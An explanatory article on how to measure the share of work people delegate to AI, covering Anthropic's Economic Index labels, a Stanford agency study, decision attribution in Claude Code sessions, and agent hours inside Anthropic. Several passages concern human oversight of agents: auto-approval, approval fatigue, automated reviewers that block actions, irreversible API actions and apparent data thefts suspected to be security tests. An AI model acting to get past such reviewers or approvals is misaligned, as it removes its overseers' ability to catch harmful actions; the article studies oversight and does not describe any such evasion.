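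A company can also use the percentage to anticipate how much checking it will need to do. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck as agents produced more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. After testing it on past changes, the company estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. AI is therefore taking over some of the reviewing as well as the writing, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

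The percentage of code or text written by AI is not enough to infer how many people work in a certain way. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traces how a widely shared post turned "80% of the code" into "80% of the engineers". AI could easily produce 80% of the lines if one engineer in five runs dozens of agents and the others write by hand, but it could also do so if every engineer uses one agent for most of her work.

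The percentage is also a poor measure of value. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic couldn't tell whether people used the code or threw it away. The percentage doesn't show who made the important decisions, which researchers have to measure separately, or who owns the copyright in a text, which depends on what the person contributed. Sumner and a user who types "rewrite this in Rust" and accepts whatever comes back would both have an AI output share of nearly 100%.

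## How much work do people hand over, according to usage records and surveys?

To tell Sumner apart from a user who types one line and accepts the answer, researchers need a record of what each wrote to the AI. AI companies have these records, and Anthropic publishes statistics from its own in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. Chat records show how people divided the work with the AI, but not what they did with the answer afterwards. Another approach is to list the tasks in a job and estimate how many of them AI does or could do.

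### How a model labels chats that nobody reads

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic has Claude, rather than its staff, read the conversations. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the person wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups similar answers to open questions. Claude then writes a short description of each group. Researchers see only the descriptions and the totals, and the software leaves out any group with too few users. Anthropic now calls this tool Anthropic Insights, but it appears as Clio in earlier studies.

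For the first Index report, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, used the tool to sort a million conversations from Claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude. Each conversation went into one of five types:

| Type | Group | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The person hands over a complete task with little further interaction. | She asks for a technical document in a different format. |
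| Feedback loop | Automation | The AI does the task, and the person reports back what happened. | She pastes in an error message, tries the fix, and pastes in the next error. |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The person and the AI refine the work together. | She asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it. |
| Learning | Augmentation | The person wants to understand something. | She asks how neural networks work. |
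| Validation | Augmentation | The person has done the work and wants it checked. | She asks whether the logic of her database query is correct. |

The two groups follow economists' distinction between technology that replaces labour and technology that makes workers more capable. The types also tended to involve different kinds of work. Most directive chats asked for writing or other content, the vast majority of feedback loops were about code, and nearly all validation chats were about translations.

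### The split since the first report

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the split on Claude.ai for three samples. The first is from December 2024, although later reports date it to January 2025.

| Sample | Automation | Augmentation | Directive chats alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

About 3% of chats fall outside both groups. The first report gave the split as 43% to 57%, which adds up to 100%.

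Automation exceeded augmentation for the first time in August 2025. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, suggested that the models had become better at producing what people wanted on the first attempt, or that people had learned to trust them with whole tasks. But Anthropic had also switched to a newer model for labelling the chats. When the researchers relabelled the August chats with the model from the previous report, automation came to 45% instead of 49%. Changing the labeller can therefore move the result by 4 points, which is half the rise since the first sample and as much as the fall by November. It is fairly certain that automation rose, because directive chats increased with either labeller and across many occupations, but much less certain by how much.

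*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that augmentation on Claude.ai had risen slightly again by February 2026 because more people were asking for explanations or checks on their work. The latest report in the series, from June 2026, uses automation shares to compare individual users, but its main text doesn't update the overall split.

Businesses that build Claude into their own software use it through the API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Automation was much more common there. Appel and colleagues classed 77% of API records in August 2025 as automation and only 12% as augmentation. This is partly because programs send the requests. For example, a company might write a program that sends every incoming invoice to Claude and stores the answer, with no person taking part in the exchange. The record can't show whether an employee checks the answers later.

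Automation still dominated API use in November 2025, but its share had fallen sharply by February 2026. One possible reason is that Claude Code, where people send follow-up messages, had become a large part of the API sample. Claude Code also splits a piece of work into many small requests, and the Index labels each as a separate task. The API series therefore doesn't track a stable group of businesses over time.

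Automation also varies between users. People who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely to delegate whole tasks and more likely to iterate. Anthropic notes that this is the opposite of what it had suggested a year earlier. In countries where few people use Claude, users tend to delegate more, even after Appel and colleagues adjusted for differences in the tasks. The automation share could therefore rise if many new users joined, even if no one changed their habits.

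### Why a feedback loop counts as automation

Handa and colleagues define a feedback loop as a task that the AI completes with "environmental feedback". In their example, the user only passes error messages from her computer to Claude. An agent that can run the code wouldn't need her for this, so it is reasonable to say that Claude is doing the task.

The case is weaker when the feedback includes the person's own judgment. Anthropic's June 2026 report illustrates a feedback loop with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. She read the email and decided that the tone was wrong, much as the user in the task-iteration example decided that the marketing strategy needed metrics. Under the 2025 wording, many people would classify this chat as augmentation.

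The choice matters because feedback loops are a large group. Subtracting directive chats from all automation leaves about 14% of chats in December 2024, 10% in August 2025 and 13% in November. If feedback loops counted as augmentation instead, the series would look like this:

| Sample | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 27% | 70% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 57% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 65% |

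Automation would still have risen and then partly fallen back, but it would never have overtaken augmentation.

Researchers who reuse the data have grouped it differently. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) counts feedback loops as augmentation and concludes that 78.7% of AI use is collaborative. It presents this result as a challenge to the idea of AI as a "job killer", but the majority depends on including feedback loops, which make up 32.5 points of it. Under Anthropic's grouping, the same data would be 46.2% augmentation and 53.8% automation. The paper's share of feedback loops is more than twice as high as the Index's, perhaps because the paper works from 3,364 patterns for separate tasks and the Index counts chats.

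*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) keeps Anthropic's grouping, which counts feedback loops as automation, and labels each task by whichever group is larger. For preparing and grading tests, automation leads augmentation by 62.1% to 36.0%. Feedback loops are only 3.9% of the chats, so counting them as augmentation would not change the label. For another task, augmentation leads by 48.2% to 47.9%, and feedback loops are 24.5% of the chats. Counting them as augmentation would widen its lead to almost 50 points.

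### A quarter of a million chats, with a different question

In a pilot programme, three outside research groups have since studied their own questions about how people use the same product. Anthropic ran the labelling and gave the groups the totals. It could object to the results only on grounds such as privacy or accuracy, and the groups were free to publish unfavourable findings.

Shao and colleagues at Stanford studied 249,834 Claude.ai chats from 25 April to 9 May 2026. They had Claude rate the person's part in each chat on their Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1, where the AI handles the task alone, to H5, where the AI needs continuous human involvement. Claude rated 72% of the chats it could rate at H4, where the person leads and the AI assists. It rated 18.2% at H1 or H2, where people left the task largely to the AI.

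The share left to AI depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Left largely to AI (H1 or H2) |
|---|---|
| Creating a slide deck | 58.7% |
| Converting a document to another format | 53.3% |
| Creating a spreadsheet | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Fixing consumer hardware | 4.2% |

The first three tasks have a clear end product, and a person can easily spot most mistakes by looking at it. Someone who asks about a symptom or a broken printer has to keep supplying information that only they have. But people also used AI in different ways for the same task. They led a substantial share of the slide-deck chats, so we can't tell how much someone handed over from the task alone.

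In 41% of chats, users asked for the complete result in one go. Shao and colleagues see this as a sign that people think of using AI as delegation. Most users still stayed involved once they had a result. At every level of stakes, the most common response was to rework the output substantially, and using it unchanged was much rarer.

People were also more careful when the stakes were higher. Of the chats where Claude could judge the task's stakes, 44% were consequential, such as a client email that needs careful wording, and another 12% were high-stakes, such as a contract or a regulatory filing. The share of people who used the output unchanged fell from 21% for the least important tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones, while the average chat length rose from 6.5 to 12.4 turns.

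The pattern changed somewhat for high-stakes tasks. The share of users who mainly adapted the output was 52%, down from 60% for consequential tasks, and the share who mainly asked for explanations was 21%, up from 11%. Shao and colleagues worry that this shift could weaken human oversight where it matters most. That may be too pessimistic, since asking why a clause is in a contract is also a way of checking it.

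### Why 18% and 45% can both describe Claude.ai

About six months earlier, the Index put automation on the same website at 45%, which is 26.8 percentage points above the Stanford figure. Some of the gap can be explained using the published numbers.

| Comparison | Index | Stanford | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 45% | 18.2% | 26.8 points |
| Both as a share of labelled chats | 46.4% | 18.2% | 28.2 points |
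| The same, without feedback loops in automation | 33.0% | 18.2% | 14.8 points |

The denominators don't explain the gap. The Stanford percentages already exclude the 2% of chats that Claude couldn't rate, and doing the same for the Index widens the gap slightly. A third of the Stanford chats involved no task with clear stakes, such as casual conversation or simple questions. Even if none of these were AI-led, the AI-led share of the remaining chats would be only 27%. The Index also includes such chats, many of them presumably under learning, so removing them only from the Stanford data would make the comparison unfair.

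Feedback loops account for about half of the gap if Claude would have rated those chats as led by the person. Claude would probably have given that rating to a chat where the user wants a more casual email, but is less likely to have given it to one where the user only pastes in error messages.

The difference in dates may explain a few of the remaining 15 points. The automation share fell by 4 points between August and November 2025, and augmentation rose slightly again by February. The Index has no comparable figure for the weeks the Stanford study covers, so this is only a rough guess.

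Most of the rest probably comes from how the two studies worded their categories. Suppose someone pastes in ten pages of meeting notes, explains her company's format and asks for minutes. Under the Index's categories, this chat would be directive, because she hands over a complete task and doesn't discuss it. The Stanford study labelled H4 "human leads, AI assists", but the explanation given to Claude was that the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". The AI couldn't have written the minutes without her notes, so this chat could easily be classified as H4. Almost every chat requires some human input, so this wording may have made the 72% too high.

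The Index measures how much people interact with the AI after asking for something, while the Stanford study is closer to measuring who is in charge. A manager who gives a clear instruction and accepts the result has both delegated the work and been in charge of it. The directive share of 32% is the most useful of these figures for judging how often people hand over a complete task in a single request.

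### How accurate are the labels?

Handa and colleagues had people check 150 of the labels, and these reviewers judged 90.7% to be the best choice of the five. The labels came from chats on which users had submitted feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the researchers to read those. Users may be more likely to submit feedback when a chat has gone unusually well or badly, so the labels could be more or less accurate for ordinary chats.

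The Stanford labels had a weaker test. For each question, the researchers took ten chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI, and compared Claude's answers with their own. Claude agreed with them on 56% at first, and they rewrote the instructions until it agreed on all ten. Because they had adjusted the instructions to fit those chats, the final 100% is not an estimate of accuracy. Even on ten new chats, a labeller that is right 74% of the time would get a perfect score about once in twenty attempts. The agency question had six possible answers, so with only ten chats, some of them can have come up only once or twice, if at all.

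Testing questions on WildChat adds to the uncertainty, because people there use AI more casually and creatively than Claude's users do. Anthropic found that some of its partners' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude chats. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the Claude chats. The wording of a question can also cause errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will give an answer for every conversation, even with little evidence, unless the question lets it say that none applies. The agency question did offer this option. The appendix also warns against citing the tool's published accuracy for judgments about behaviour, because the original tests covered only the topics of conversations.

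None of this casts doubt on the large differences between tasks. Only a very poor labeller would produce a gap between 58.7% for slide decks and 4.9% for medical guidance by accident. The overall figure of 18.2% is less certain because it could change by several points with a different model or a different sentence in the instructions.

Both studies also leave out the work that people are most likely to hand over. Shao and colleagues excluded Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent products, and the Index figures for 2025 came from the ordinary chat website. In the June report, the median conversation for writing a blog post in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the median Claude Code session for the same purpose had one human message.

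As work moves to agents, the chat figures may change for reasons that have little to do with how much people delegate overall. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to a chat website and hand over 45 of them completely. If 20 of those 45 move to an agent, the website's automation share falls to 25 out of 80, or 31%, although people still hand over 45 tasks in total. If instead 20 of the other 55 tasks move and people now hand those over too, the website's share rises to 45 out of 80, or 56%, while the overall share rises to 65 out of 100. Anthropic describes coding work as moving in the second way, from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated use elsewhere.

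A share of chats doesn't measure a share of work, because converting a file counts as much as a long discussion of a contract. In February 2026, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal rather than for work. People may also edit an answer after they leave the chat, in which case labelling the chat "directive" would understate their part.

### The share of tasks in a job

Task share starts from a job's list of tasks, usually the one in O\*NET, instead of from chats. Anthropic distinguishes several versions of it, which it calls exposure:

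| Measure | Which of a job's tasks it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical exposure | Those a language model could do in principle | Ratings of each task |
| Observed exposure | Those people already use Claude for | Usage records |
| Reported exposure | Those workers say AI could do entirely on its own today | Survey |
| Anticipated exposure | Those workers expect AI to be able to do in 12 months | Survey |

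Observed exposure depends on how much use is required to count. In the first Index report, a task counted if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from five accounts. By that rule, about 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% had it in three-quarters. For physical therapists, the share of tasks was 25%, because people used Claude for research and for explaining conditions to patients, but not for hands-on treatment. Across all samples up to February 2026, 49% of jobs had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks.

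A low threshold helps show where AI is starting to appear, but it is a poor measure of how much of a task AI has taken over. Patient education would still count even if therapists were doing nearly all of it themselves. Some of the users may not be therapists, since the records show what people asked about but not their jobs, so someone planning her own diet can add to the exposure of dietitians.

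Anthropic measured reported exposure through a survey of Claude users that it launched in April 2026, and published results from about 9,700 of them in June. Respondents chose one of five bands, from almost none to nearly all, for the share of their tasks that AI could do entirely on its own. Anthropic linked their answers to a sample of up to 20 sessions each, including sessions with its agents, and left out anyone with fewer than five sessions.

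Close to six in ten respondents chose a higher band for the following year than for the present, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People with at least 15 years' experience put the current share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named judgment and knowledge of the situation. Experienced workers may give lower estimates because they have more of both, or because they have tried fewer of their tasks with AI.

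Reported exposure was generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. This makes sense because workers may know that AI could do a task and still do it themselves. Part of the difference also comes from who answered the survey. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employees, only 12% were women, and all used Claude regularly. The survey is a poor guide to what workers in general think, but it can show how views differ among frequent AI users.

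People who handed over more of their sessions thought AI could do more of their job. They were also more optimistic about their pay and job security, and reported learning from AI about as often as everyone else. Delegating whole tasks may have shown them what AI can do, but people who already thought AI was capable may also have been more willing to delegate. A survey also can't establish whether their skills are declining, because people can lose a skill without noticing.

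Employers' estimates cover the whole economy more directly. In the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, employers estimated that people did 47% of work tasks mainly by themselves, technology did 22%, and the two did 30% together. They expected roughly a third in each category by 2030. The share done mainly by people would then fall by about 14 points, most of which would go to technology alone and only about 3 to combined work.

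These figures cover all machines and software, from factory robots to language models. They also rest on the impressions of managers, who may not know how their staff use AI. The combined category doesn't separate supervision from collaboration, and if someone checks an agent's report only briefly, her employer might reasonably count the report as the work of technology alone.

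## Who makes the decisions when an agent does the work?

An employer who credits a report to technology alone may overlook the person who decided what it should cover. Decision share is a way to measure that person's contribution. Anthropic measured it in its June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

### How decision attribution works

The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the transcript of a session and lists all the meaningful decisions in it.
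2. The model sorts them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).
3. It assigns each decision to the user or to Claude.
4. The user's decisions of each kind, divided by all the decisions of that kind, give two percentages for the session.

Using this method, Anthropic found that people made, on average, about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. Some of this difference follows from the definition of delegation, since delegating a task means having someone else carry it out. Claude's share of the planning decisions, about 30%, was less predictable.

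The developer's delete button shows how the calculation works. Suppose the model finds nine decisions in her session:

| Decision | Kind | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Let users delete records from the dashboard | Planning | Developer |
| Move deleted records to an archive with a time limit | Planning | Developer |
| Show a warning before each deletion | Planning | Developer |
| Which checks the finished work must pass | Planning | Agent |
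| Which files to change | Execution | Agent |
| How to mark a record as archived | Execution | Agent |
| How to clear out expired records | Execution | Agent |
| Which commands to run | Execution | Agent |
| How to word the warning | Execution | Developer |

She made three of the four planning decisions (75%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%). But these percentages depend on how the model divides the same session into decisions. "An archive with a time limit" could count as three decisions: to keep the records, to hide them from the dashboard, and to erase them after two years. If the model lists those separately, she made five of six planning decisions (83%). If it instead splits the agent's choice of checks into three, she made three of six (50%).

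It is also difficult to determine who made each decision. The developer chose the archive only because the agent had found old invoices that referred to the records, yet the method has to credit the whole decision to either her or the agent. If the model credits the agent, her share of the planning drops from 75% to 50%.

Over 400,000 sessions, such errors partly cancel out if the model splits both sides' decisions equally often, but it may not. A transcript contains every command the agent ran but only as much of the user's thinking as she typed. If she spends ten minutes choosing between two designs and then writes one sentence, the model may count a single decision, which would make the human shares too low. Anthropic reports that its classifiers mostly agreed with a strong reference model. It doubts that people could settle the disagreements, because a session can be so long and complicated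 that human labels might be unreliable too. Either figure could easily be wrong by ten points, but the gap between 70% and 20% is large enough that even a good deal of error wouldn't close it.

### What happens after each prompt

Anthropic also counted how many actions Claude took for each message from the user, which doesn't require defining a decision. Claude took 10 actions per message on average. It still took about 8 even when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and it took about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions itself.

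Other data give similar averages. In sessions collected for *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests of agent behaviour from real use, Claude Code made nine tool calls per user message (52.4 for every 5.8). *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, also about nine per prompt, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their sessions. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, reports that a study of 13.5 million sessions found averages of 43.6 tool calls and 6.1 turns, or about seven calls per turn.

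These numbers depend on what counts as a prompt. In *TraceDance*, about a quarter of the messages that Claude Code received in the user's name were reminders and other text generated by software. Counting them as prompts would lower the average from nine to under seven. A minority of very long sessions also pulls the averages up, since the median session in Vaughan's summary had only 13 tool calls.

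#### Novices and experts

Claude also rated each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job. An accountant who has never used Python can be rated an expert if they know exactly which rules a reconciliation program must enforce. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language is rated a beginner.

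| | Novice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per prompt | About 5 | About 12 (expert) |
| Words of output per prompt | About 600 | About 3,200 (expert) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

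Verified success means the model rated the user's goal as achieved and found hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit.

The differences in actions and output are much smaller when Anthropic adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Each step up the scale is then associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output, which compounds over the four steps from novice to expert to about 41% more actions and 63% more output. Without the adjustment, experts get more than twice as many actions and five times as many words as novices. Much of that gap comes from what experts work on and which models they use.

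The success rates are also hard to attribute to expertise because the expertise rating and the verdict on success come from the same transcript. A user whose session happens to go smoothly has fewer chances to look confused, and so may be rated as more expert. Anthropic compared similar tasks, which helps, but it couldn't assign expertise at random.

A study by the economist Suproteem Sarkar of tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, points in the same direction. It found that experienced developers write more plans before they start coding, according to Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*. The effect is small. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* puts it at 1.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of work experience.

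### How long agents run without a person

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured autonomy by how long turns in Claude Code lasted. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and almost every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic suggests that it then fell somewhat because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

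In newer data from Baumann and colleagues, which run up to September 2026, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The two studies cover different groups of users, so they don't show a trend, but both found that people mostly used Claude Code in short bursts.

Turn length is a poor guide to how much an agent does by itself. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and so does an agent that divides the work among other agents. The measure also leaves out an agent's idle time between turns.

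*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, measured the size of people's requests to Codex, the company's agent, instead. A model estimated how long each task would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request in the month estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Because one such request is enough for a user to be counted, this share would also rise if people simply used Codex more often. The estimates come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners had let OpenAI train on their data.

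Johnston and colleagues also found that the first message in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. People tend to hand over the largest piece of work first and then refine it. This fits Anthropic's finding that people make most of the planning decisions, though Johnston and colleagues measured what people asked for, not who made the decisions.

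### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used automatic approval, rather than the default of approving each action, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. On their own, these figures make it look as if people stop supervising once they get used to the agent.

But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A newcomer who checks every action beforehand has little reason to interrupt, whereas an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

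This is plausible, but the same figures could arise without anyone changing their habits. The comparison covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have approved everything automatically from their first week. Following the same users over time would help to separate learning from selection. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention.

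Some interruptions have little to do with supervision. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Impatience could therefore explain some of the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9%.

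#### Do people tire of approving?

People may also turn on automatic approval because they are tired of approving requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests and, over time, stop paying close attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem at Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. If this is right, turning approvals off gives up less supervision than it seems to, because users were already approving requests without checking them closely.

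The 93% doesn't show that people have stopped reading, because any careful reviewer will approve most requests if most are harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate AI reviewer for Codex that approves about 99% of the actions it checks, and boredom can't explain that rate. To find out whether people have stopped reading, we would need to know how many harmful requests they approve.

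All three companies now offer such reviewers, which complicates the measurement. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, so only three reached the user. At Cursor, where automatic review is the default for new users, the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats in that mode have at least one interruption.

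A person who turns on the automated reviewer makes one decision in place of hundreds of small ones, so a low rate of human approval no longer means that the agent's actions go unchecked.

#### Objecting after the fact

What people write after an agent's turn ends is the best evidence that they still supervise it. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The rate was roughly the same in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. These users volunteered to publish their sessions, though, so they may be unusually attentive.

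*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) found that developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision when they used an agent. In the study, 24 developers worked on an unfamiliar codebase with GitHub Copilot, either as an assistant that answers questions or as an agent. With the agent, they finished 61.7% faster and reported a 57.4% lower workload, but their code was not significantly more correct. The sample was small, and people new to a codebase know less about what to object to. If the open-source developers in the larger dataset were working on their own projects, most were better placed to notice problems.

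People who stop approving each step generally seem to keep supervising. It is much less clear whether experience causes this change, and interruptions and complaints don't show how many mistakes people miss.

#### When the agent stops to ask

Agents also return decisions to people by asking questions. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask at the wrong moments.

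Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, more often than it asked for clarification (about 3%). Anthropic found the reverse. The difference may be partly due to definitions, because 21% of the stops Anthropic analysed were to gather diagnostic information or test results, which a stricter count of clarifying questions might exclude. The users and the versions of Claude also differed. It is hard to say how often agents consult people when they should until someone applies one definition to both sets of sessions.

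### What the API records show

Claude Code is one product, used mostly by programmers, so Anthropic's February study also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API to cover agents that other companies have built. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a human in the loop in some way and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

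The 73% figure is an upper bound on visible human involvement. The researchers checked by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates comments receives messages written by people, but those people aren't directing the agent. The remaining 27% is more reliable, though staff may still have checked those results later.

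People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Wilmers and colleagues similarly found that human attention has become the main limit on agents' output inside Anthropic.

Anthropic can't reliably link separate API calls into sessions, so it can't calculate turn lengths for API work or tell who planned it. A job with 200 calls also counts 200 times as much as a job with one. The same problem affects the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions. If these actions occurred at random, a job of 40 actions would have about a 27% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, which would make the true share of jobs lower, but that share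 can't be calculated from the records. Some of the actions may not be real, since Anthropic can't confirm that financial trades went through and suspects that many apparent data thefts were security tests.

### The same task in chat and in an agent

In the June 2026 report of its Economic Index, Anthropic had a classifier rate how much Claude decided on its own in each conversation, from 1 for none to 5 for extreme. Translations and calculations got the lowest ratings, while websites, games and presentations got some of the highest because they require many choices. How much Claude decides is separate from how much of a task someone hands over. A person who asks for a translation and does nothing else has automated the whole task, but Claude has little to decide because it has to follow the original text.

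On average, Claude Code sessions rated 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat or Cowork, and the rating was higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. As an example of greater delegation, Anthropic cites blog posts, which took a median of 13 rounds in chat and one prompt in Claude Code. The number of prompts may exaggerate the contrast, though, because a single prompt can be anything from "write something about our new product" to an outline with two pages of notes and a list of phrases to avoid.

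Better models explain only part of the gap. Claude Code users used Opus, Anthropic's more capable model at the time, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% in chat and Cowork. But when Anthropic compared only conversations with Sonnet, a less capable model, Claude Code was still 0.26 points higher.

#### Do people grant agents less autonomy than they could?

Anthropic thinks agents are capable of more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". One of its arguments is that the longest turns grew smoothly between October and January, with no jumps when new models came out, so people must have been making more use of abilities the models already had. Another is that, between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But people should intervene less if an agent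 succeeds twice as often, so this second result could equally mean that autonomy kept pace with ability.

Anthropic also contrasts turns of about 42 minutes with an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. METR's figure measures capability, not how people divide work with an agent, and Anthropic says the two aren't directly comparable. An agent might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours, and a user who needs a heading changed doesn't need a longer turn.

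The comparison between products is better evidence, because the model is the same in both. People left more decisions to Sonnet in Claude Code than in chat, so Sonnet could evidently take on more than chat users gave it. But people may choose Claude Code when they already know what they want and chat when they don't. Someone who goes through 13 rounds on a blog post may not trust Claude to write it alone, or she may be using the drafts to work out what she thinks.

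## How are hours and attention divided between people and agents?

A user who gets a blog post from a single prompt may have spent a minute or an hour writing that prompt. Time share would distinguish these cases, but measuring it requires a record of how long the person and the agent each worked. The fullest such record comes from Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which Wilmers and colleagues published in October 2026. They combined employment records, logs of AI use, output figures for several jobs, a staff survey, Slack activity, calendars and interviewers' scorecards for people the company had hired. They also interviewed 17 employees. Anthropic released only totals, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis.

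### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Agents at Anthropic worked more hours than employees for the first time in March 2026, and by August they worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one.

According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the March figure includes agents that run on their own, while the August figure includes only sessions that employees direct. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, also notes that the six-to-one August ratio leaves out fully autonomous fleets. Employee-directed agents therefore can't have worked much more than one hour per employee hour in March, so their ratio grew about sixfold or more in five months.

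PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean developer forum, gives the rules behind the August figure:

- It covers interactive sessions that employees started themselves.
- It adds in the time of subagents, the helpers to which an agent gives parts of its task.
- Time spent generating text and using tools counts.
- Waits of more than 30 minutes don't count.
- Employees' hours are the number of staff multiplied by 40 hours a week.

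Under these rules, an agent and nine subagents that run for an hour add ten agent hours, although the employee waited only one. Assuming a 40-hour working week, a ratio of six to one means 240 agent hours a week for each employee. A week has 168 hours, so this is equivalent to 1.4 agents per employee running day and night. If employees actually worked 50 hours, the ratio would fall to 4.8.

The rule about waiting creates more uncertainty, because it doesn't specify whether shorter waits count toward agent hours. Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. All six agent hours were work if none of the shorter waits count, but as little as 1.2 hours may have been work if they all do.

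### Why the agents are mostly waiting

The 80% figure fits Wilmers and colleagues' conclusion that human attention limits what agents produce, but it doesn't show how much more the agents would get done if people answered faster.

Suppose an agent works for ten minutes per turn, and a developer then needs ten minutes to review the result and write the next message. With one agent, she is busy half the time. With two, she reviews one agent's work while the other runs, and has no time to spare. Opening more sessions after that only makes each agent wait longer:

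| Sessions open | Turns finished per hour | Time each agent spends waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 80% |
| 10 | 6 | 90% |

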